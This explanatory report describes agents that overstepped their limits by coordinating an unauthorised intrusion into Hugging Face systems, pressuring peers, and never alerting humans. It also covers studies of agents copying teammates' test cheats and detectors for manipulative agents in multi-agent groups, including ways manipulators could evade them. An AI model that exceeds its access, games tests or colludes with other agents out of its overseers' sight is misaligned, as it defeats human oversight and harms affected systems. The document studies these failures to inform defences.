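The agents also took on different roles. The newcomer with the larger budget, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, sent hundreds of assignments. Some of the agents it chose became recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and asked them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but might teach the group something about the scorer. When one recruit hesitated, another agent told it that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, and that the result could "save hundreds". The recruit appears to have agreed.

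### What agents with doubts did

Many agents recognised that the intrusion was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Another paused because it had no permission to touch Hugging Face's systems. A third agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation, although the third agent had no authority to give it.

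Some agents refused to take part, including two that OpenAI quotes as judging the activity wrong. In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Agents on the board could therefore restrain one another, but in this case they stopped only the email, not the intrusion itself.

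METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. When an agent left without posting a message, its doubts went unrecorded, so newcomers read mainly the messages of agents that had stayed.

### Did a few agents steer the rest?

METR estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on 9 July to 5% on 11 July. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. These are large shares for one agent among hundreds, but they don't show how much its assignments changed what other agents did, since some of the nine might have done the same work unasked.

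PHASEONE10841 drew attention to a dataset on Hugging Face on 9 July, and other agents followed up. Once the intrusion was under way, PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments, while other agents became the main coordinators. Early posts helped set the direction, but no single agent seems to have controlled what followed.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the intrusion took part in it. Participation rose quickly from about 20% after one agent confirmed a first success. The rise is consistent with a tipping point, but also with news reaching every agent at once. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 hoped to learn about the scorer and 21 wanted to help their peers or the group (an agent could have several motives). Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so most apparently joined without being ordered to.

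A language model sorted these motives, and METR's researchers had no time to check the results closely. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of their analysis, even though copies of it had taken part in the intrusion. They found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler ones.

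A more basic limitation is that the transcripts come only from agents that used the board. They show what these agents read, wrote and reasoned, but not what similar agents would have done without it. The sudden end of many runs early on 12 July doesn't provide this comparison either. Activity fell after the main coordinators stopped, but a large share of the other agents stopped at the same moment.

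### Shortcuts copied from colleagues

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code would fail that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An agent could accept the failure, report the fault or cheat. When agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

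The gap between 94% and 4% overstates the influence of the teammate, because these records came from live teams. A problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt its teammates too, so the two groups differed in more than what they had seen. In another experiment, Vaid planted the cheats and varied only their number:

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
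|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For GPT-5.6 Luna, one accepted cheat therefore raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points rather than 90. The 44% baseline probably reflects a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents that saw this sentence but no teammate's work cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents with an empty record and no such sentence.

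An accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a working method. Permission matters, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added about an audit reversing the acceptance, but copying was still common after that. Whether the cheat came from a teammate mattered less. All 84 agents copied it when the record attributed it to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

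Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated even after an honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, compared with 20% when the record had left the cheat unlabelled.

In this experiment, the influence of seeing an accepted cheat carried over to new problems mostly through the agent's context rather than through written notes. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

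In a second randomised study, peers had a much smaller average effect. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) put 1,260 agents into teams with a scripted teammate and gave each agent its own impossible coding task. The agents cheated 66.2% of the time when the teammate said it had cheated, 62.9% when it stayed silent and 55.7% when it said it had reported the problem honestly.

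These averages combine models that behaved very differently. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the three figures were 98.3%, 78.3% and 45%. Two Claude models never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. It had usually cheated before the teammate posted, and it never read the message, so the message could not have influenced it. Also, the teammate in Ozer and colleagues' study only remarked on its own task, whereas Vaid's agents saw working code for the problem they were working on. This may explain much of the difference between the studies.

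Cheating agents also adopted the teammate's excuse. When the teammate claimed that everyone cheats on such tests, 13.7% of the cheating agents described cheating as normal, compared with 3.4% when the teammate stayed silent. Several called cheating the team's norm.

### Influence, a shared prior or better information

The agents on OpenAI's board may have influenced one another socially, much as agents follow the majority when they see a list of others' choices. The GO message and the pressure on recruits fit this reading best. In both cases, a peer's demand changed what an agent was about to do but contained no new evidence that the act was permitted.

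Boards kept appearing because the agents shared a prior. About 95% of the agents in the intrusion ran on one internal model, so many would have reached the same conclusions without any contact. Agents had already set up another board about five hours before PHASEONE10841 posted its request, and PHASEONE10841 did not know about it. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, probably as a side effect of teaching models to cooperate through an approved tool. The internal model's training also overlapped with the period when the first board existed, and erasing that board did not remove what the model may have learned from using it. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) he was "not so surprised" that the agents worked together, since collaboration between agents is a trend in the industry.

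The agents may also simply have pursued their own tasks with better information. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An agent that was stuck had good reason to read about others' discoveries, and nearly all the agents that joined during the busiest hour hoped to learn about the scorer. This explains less well why some agents risked their own task for the group. Many believed they were already disqualified, which made the sacrifice seem small, but one agreed to end its run early even though it had a very large budget left.

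Each reading explains a different part of what happened, and the record doesn't show how much each factor contributed to the intrusion. Measuring that would require running the same agents again with an altered board, such as one that kept the technical findings but dropped the assignments and the calls to GO. OpenAI has deactivated the internal model and restricted access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available to test, but it accounted for only about 5% of the agents in the intrusion and may respond to its peers differently than the internal model did.

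## Detecting a manipulated consensus

Detecting a manipulated consensus means finding out whether the agents influenced one another, whether some of them pushed the outcome, and which ones did. No current method answers all three questions. Measuring influence requires running the group again under controlled conditions. The agents on OpenAI's board left an unusually full record, but it doesn't show how much they influenced one another. The tools for finding culprits flag agents or messages that look unusual, which doesn't prove that they changed the result.

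### Influence or a shared prior

Yang's susceptibility measure records how far an agent follows one neighbour's opinion. It is precise, with 95% intervals less than 0.025 wide, and it shows that an agent can be influenced, but it can't establish whether anyone influenced the agent in a particular discussion.

Yang's test comes closer to detecting manipulation. The experimenter starts the same group from several average opinions, plots the final average against the starting one, and fits a straight line. A slope near 1 means the group kept its starting average, as it does when agents average one another's opinions. A slope near 0 means the group ended at the same average wherever it started, so the models' prior probably determined the outcome.

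Suppose a group that starts at 20 ends at 60, and ends at 75 when it starts at 80. The line through these points is

final = 55 + 0.25 × start.

When a group's final average opinion is 55 + 0.25 × its starting average, a quarter of any difference in the starting average remains in the final one. A group that started at 55 / (1 − 0.25), or about 73, would stay there, so this is the opinion that attracts the group.

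A weak prior can have a large effect because agents also pass it on to one another. If each update gives the neighbours' opinions a weight γ and the prior a weight η, the prior's share in the final result is

κ = η / (1 − γ),

and the slope of the line is 1 − κ. With γ = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the prior has a tenth of the weight in each update but half of it in the end.

Yang used the test to re-examine a 2023 finding by Chuang and co-authors that groups of language-model agents reach consensus. They had attributed this to the models' inherent bias towards accurate answers. Yang ran four 2026 models on six claims, four debatable and two settled. On the claim that vaccines are harmful, the average fell by 28 points in Claude groups, 27 in GPT-5.5 groups, 6.5 in DeepSeek groups and 0.4 in Gemini groups. On the claim that the Earth is flat, it fell by 46 points in both Claude and GPT-5.5 groups, by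 18 in DeepSeek groups and hardly at all in Gemini groups.

A bias towards accuracy can't explain every consensus. On debatable questions the groups kept their starting average, and on settled ones the prior overrode it in only some models. But Yang ran new groups with newer models, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happened in 2023.

The flat Earth is also an awkward test case because the right answer is at the end of the scale, so opinions can move in only one direction. Yang therefore added three facts with answers further from the ends. The table gives the slopes.

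| Model | Water on the Earth's surface (71%) | Water in the body (60%) | Oxygen in the air (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

A slope near 1, which Yang interprets as genuine averaging, would also appear if the agents ignored one another, because neither their opinions nor the average would change. The experimenter therefore also has to check the spread of opinions, which shrinks when agents average but would stay the same if they ignored one another.

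A slope near 0 is also ambiguous, because a committed agent at 90 brings an averaging group to 90 from any start, just as a shared prior of 90 would. Asking fresh agents the same question can distinguish the two causes. If they answer 30 on their own and the group always ends near 90, something inside the group is moving it there. This check would miss a manipulator that promotes what the models already believe.

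A straight line also fits some groups poorly. In the metastable groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied, a few more agents starting on one side could reverse the outcome, so the slope depends on which starting points the experimenter picks. A transcript of a real discussion contains only one starting point, which isn't enough to fit a line.

### One neighbour and several

Yang's one-neighbour test ranked the groups in reverse order, since the models it rated least susceptible were the ones that converged. The table compares its results with those of the test in which agents faced a group arguing in prose, and with the final spread of opinions among six copies of each model.

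| Model | Susceptibility to one neighbour's number | Susceptibility to a group in prose | Final spread of opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |

The split between the first two models and the other three persisted in groups of ten and on sparser networks, although Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged only partly when each agent had two neighbours.

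Across sixteen models, eleven of them with public weights, the more a model's agents yielded to a group, the closer together they ended up (the correlation between susceptibility and final spread was −0.70). Susceptibility accounts for about half of the variation in final spread between models. Mixtral 8x22B was the one clear exception, as its agents yielded readily in the test but stayed apart in discussion.

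These results are a problem for models that add up neighbours' opinions, such as DeGroot's averaging and the Friedkin-Johnsen model. These models predict that if one neighbour moves an agent, five who agree will move it at least as far. The results fit this prediction when groups stated only numbers, as five neighbours raised Claude's susceptibility from 0.15 to 0.42 and GPT-5.5's from 0.18 to 0.67. DeepSeek's results in prose did not fit, because its susceptibility was 0.27 to a single neighbour's argument and about 0.01 to a group's.

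Yang also argues against adding because, among the fifteen models with both measurements, those that yielded more to one neighbour tended to yield less to a group (a rank correlation of −0.48, p = 0.07). Models that add up opinions could still show this pattern, although Yang claims they could not. For example, one model might have a susceptibility of 0.4 to both one neighbour and five, and another 0.2 to one and 0.6 to five. Both are consistent with adding, yet the model that yields more to one neighbour yields less to five. DeepSeek's drop from 0.27 to 0.01 is better evidence against adding than the correlation is.

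Averaging models may still describe a group well if researchers fit them to that group's own discussions, as Abedini and colleagues did. But researchers can't rely on weights measured between pairs of agents to predict a larger discussion.

### Looking for agents that stand out

Most tools for finding culprits treat the group as a graph of who said what to whom. The system that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe goes through these steps after every round of discussion:

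1. A text-embedding model turns each agent's statements and messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
2. A neural network for graphs combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it hears from.
3. The network estimates the probability that the agent is an attacker.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of every agent it flags, so that the others no longer read its messages.

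Wang and colleagues trained the G-Safeguard network on discussions between GPT-4o mini agents in which they had labelled the attackers. The attackers spread false information from their instructions, memory or tools. In most tests with other models, G-Safeguard recognised attackers with over 75% accuracy. A version trained on groups of eight also worked in groups of 20 to 80. After three rounds in a group of 65, 51% of the agents behaved wrongly or maliciously without G-Safeguard, compared with 12% with it.

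When the attack came through tools, Claude 3.5 Haiku agents misbehaved more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four network layouts. Wang and colleagues point out that G-Safeguard acts only after an attack has begun, when some agents may already have adopted the false answer.

G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attackers, which the owner of a new system rarely has. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal discussions only. It creates artificial attackers by adding random noise to the numbers that represent some agents' statements, and the detector learns to distinguish these agents from the rest.

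Both tools look for agents that behave suspiciously, but an honest agent that has come to believe a falsehood behaves suspiciously too. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore built *PropGuard* to trace the falsehood to its source. It uses a graph with a separate point for each agent in each round. A trained model starts from the most suspicious points, follows the links and collects what looks like the path of the attack. The system treats harmful points with no harmful predecessor as sources, corrects them and reruns what came after them, instead of cutting agents off.

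In one test, agents in a chain answered common-sense questions under attack. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time without a defence, 27% with G-Safeguard, 30% with *INFA-Guard* (2026), another successor, and 16% with PropGuard. But the tracing depends on recognising the manipulator's own message as harmful. A manipulator that passes on only the true reports favouring one side may look harmless, and the search could then trace the attack to the first honest agent that drew the wrong conclusion from them.

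### Harder tests for the detectors

The early tests used fairly obvious attackers. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated them with attackers that imitated the format and style of honest agents' messages. They also tested groups without rounds, where each agent acts whenever it has work to do. The table gives the ranges over five sets of tasks. A false alarm means flagging an honest agent.

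| Detector | Attackers caught, with rounds | False alarms, with rounds | Attackers caught, without rounds | False alarms, without rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| Xu and colleagues' detector | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

Without rounds, G-Safeguard did little better than a coin toss, and BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than attackers.

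Xu and colleagues' detector reads activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. It averages the activations from normal runs and flags an agent whose activations point in a sufficiently different direction. Setting it up takes about 50 normal runs. The defender must be able to read the model's internals, so the detector doesn't work on commercial models accessible only through an interface. Nor does it work on the most worrying kind of insider, an agent that somebody else runs on their own computer.

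*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on agents running recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The agents solved escape-room puzzles, and the detectors had to find the wrong steps among 17,180 actions. The wrong steps were honest mistakes, so the test is weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch deliberate deception. The benchmark measured the probability that a detector scores a random wrong step higher than a random correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With fully labelled training data, G-Safeguard reached 0.83, but XGBoost, a general-purpose method for tabular data, reached 0.88. The best method without training examples reached only 0.60.

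Ma and colleagues also found that the step that started a chain of errors was usually a little harder to detect than an isolated error, while steps in the middle of a chain were easier to detect. If manipulation spreads in the same way, detectors will tend to find the agents it has affected before they find its source.

### Scoring single messages

A system can also judge each message separately. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) score messages for factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language. They run each message through Llama 3.1 8B and record its attention, meaning how heavily each part of the model weights the message's text, rather than asking a model to assess the message. Six simple statistical models, trained on messages that each broke one of the six standards, turn these patterns into probabilities.

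In groups of four agents, the system caught between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, depending on the attack and the task, and flagged 7% to 10% of messages in discussions without an attack. It still caught 75% to 84% when three of the four agents were malicious, although its false alarm rate rose to about 15%. A detector that compares agents with the majority would have trouble in a group like this, where most agents are malicious.

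Factual accuracy was the weakest score. Used alone, it flagged 91% of false messages but also 33% of acceptable ones, so He and colleagues pass uncertain cases to another model that can search the web. This weakness matters because a skilled manipulator can write clearly, consistently and on topic. Ju and colleagues trained an insider that did so, and a monitor rarely identified it.

The system also removes any agent that has had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 queries. In the tests, this rule removed every attacker, and it removed no honest agents in groups without an attack. But those attackers manipulated all the time. Suppose the system flags 85% of malicious messages and 8% of honest ones. An agent that manipulates in half of its messages would then have about 47% of them flagged, so it would not be removed.

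### Manipulators that know about the detector

None of these tests uses a manipulator trained to evade the detector. He and colleagues dismiss this possibility as unrealistic because an attacker would need access to the trust scores. But the scores come from a public model, and the researchers have released their data and code, so an attacker could build a copy and practise on it. The insider in Abedini and colleagues' study, which behaved well during the warm-up, needed even less knowledge.

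Xu and colleagues call adaptive attacks an open challenge. In groups that interact in rounds, their detector keeps updating its baseline for normal behaviour from the agents it has not flagged. A manipulator that changes its behaviour gradually could therefore shift the baseline. A detector with a fixed baseline could wrongly flag honest agents, whose behaviour also changes as they take on new tasks. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) proposes a compromise that updates the baseline slowly and the model of attacks quickly, and labels unfamiliar attacks as unknown.

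### Honest dissenters and invented crowds

BlindGuard's suspicion score for an agent is the average similarity between that agent and all the agents in the group, with a minus sign in front:

s(i) = −(1/N) Σ_j sim(i, j).

Suppose four of five agents give similar answers, with a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the fifth. Each agent has a similarity of 1 to itself. The four each score −0.78 and the fifth scores −0.36, so the fifth is the most suspicious. It would get the same score whether it was a manipulator or an expert who opened the boxes while the others guessed. If it was the expert, cutting off its links would isolate the only agent able to correct the group's error.

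The formula also assumes that attackers are a minority. If 60 of 100 agents are a manipulator's copies and the similarities are the same as before, the copies have an average similarity of 0.62 and the honest agents 0.48, so the honest agents look like the anomaly.

Such a majority may be easy to create. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that one adversary could run thousands of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and its own memory and style. People may take agreement among many apparently independent accounts as evidence, although all the accounts express one operator's view. The warning is mainly a projection about social media, but the tactic would work just as well on agents that follow the majority in a list.

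Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for behaviour too similar to be independent. Personas that vary their wording and posting times weaken that signal. Genuine campaigns also often produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a stricter detector will wrongly flag more real people. Schroeder and colleagues note that falsely accusing someone of being a bot can also be a way to discredit them. They expect a lasting arms race in which defenders can make attacks harder but not rule them out.

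AI agents are even more likely to behave alike for innocent reasons. Copies of one model share a prior, and thousands of Moltbook's agents followed the same checklist. Similar behaviour is therefore poor evidence that one person controls them. Records of who registered and pays for each agent would be better evidence, provided that the operator can't falsify those too.

### When manipulators are rare

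Even a good detector mostly accuses the innocent if there are few manipulators to find. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are manipulators, and a detector catches 90% of manipulators and flags 5% of honest agents. It flags 9 manipulators and about 50 of the 990 honest agents, so only 15% of the flagged agents are guilty. In general,

share guilty = dq / [dq + f(1 − q)],

where q is the share of manipulators in the group, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The table applies this to the best results that Xu and colleagues measured for each detector.

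| Detector | Manipulators flagged, of 10 | Honest agents flagged, of 990 | Share of flagged agents that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard, with rounds | 6.3 | 297 | 2% |
| G-Safeguard, with rounds | 8.2 | 198 | 4% |
| G-Safeguard, without rounds | 5.5 | 446 | 1% |
| Xu and colleagues' detector, with rounds | 9.5 | 40 | 19% |

The published results look much better because the test groups contained far more attackers, up to 40% of the agents. At 40%, with the same G-Safeguard rates, 73% of the flagged agents would be attackers.

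Checking after every round increases the number of honest agents flagged. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, 40% of honest agents would be flagged at least once in ten rounds. Requiring two flags reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. The detector in the first example would then flag about 8 manipulators and 2.5 honest agents. But an honest dissenter that looks odd in one check will probably look odd in the next, so it may be flagged twice.

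Removing agents on such evidence can do more harm than good. In a test where five agents had specialised roles, Xu and colleagues found that G-Safeguard lowered the share of completed tasks from 96% to 68% by cutting off suspects. A flag is better used to choose which agents to examine. The owner can change the evidence a flagged agent sees and check whether its position changes, as an honest expert's would. Matched runs with and without the agent, like those with the security monitors, can then show whether it affected the outcome.
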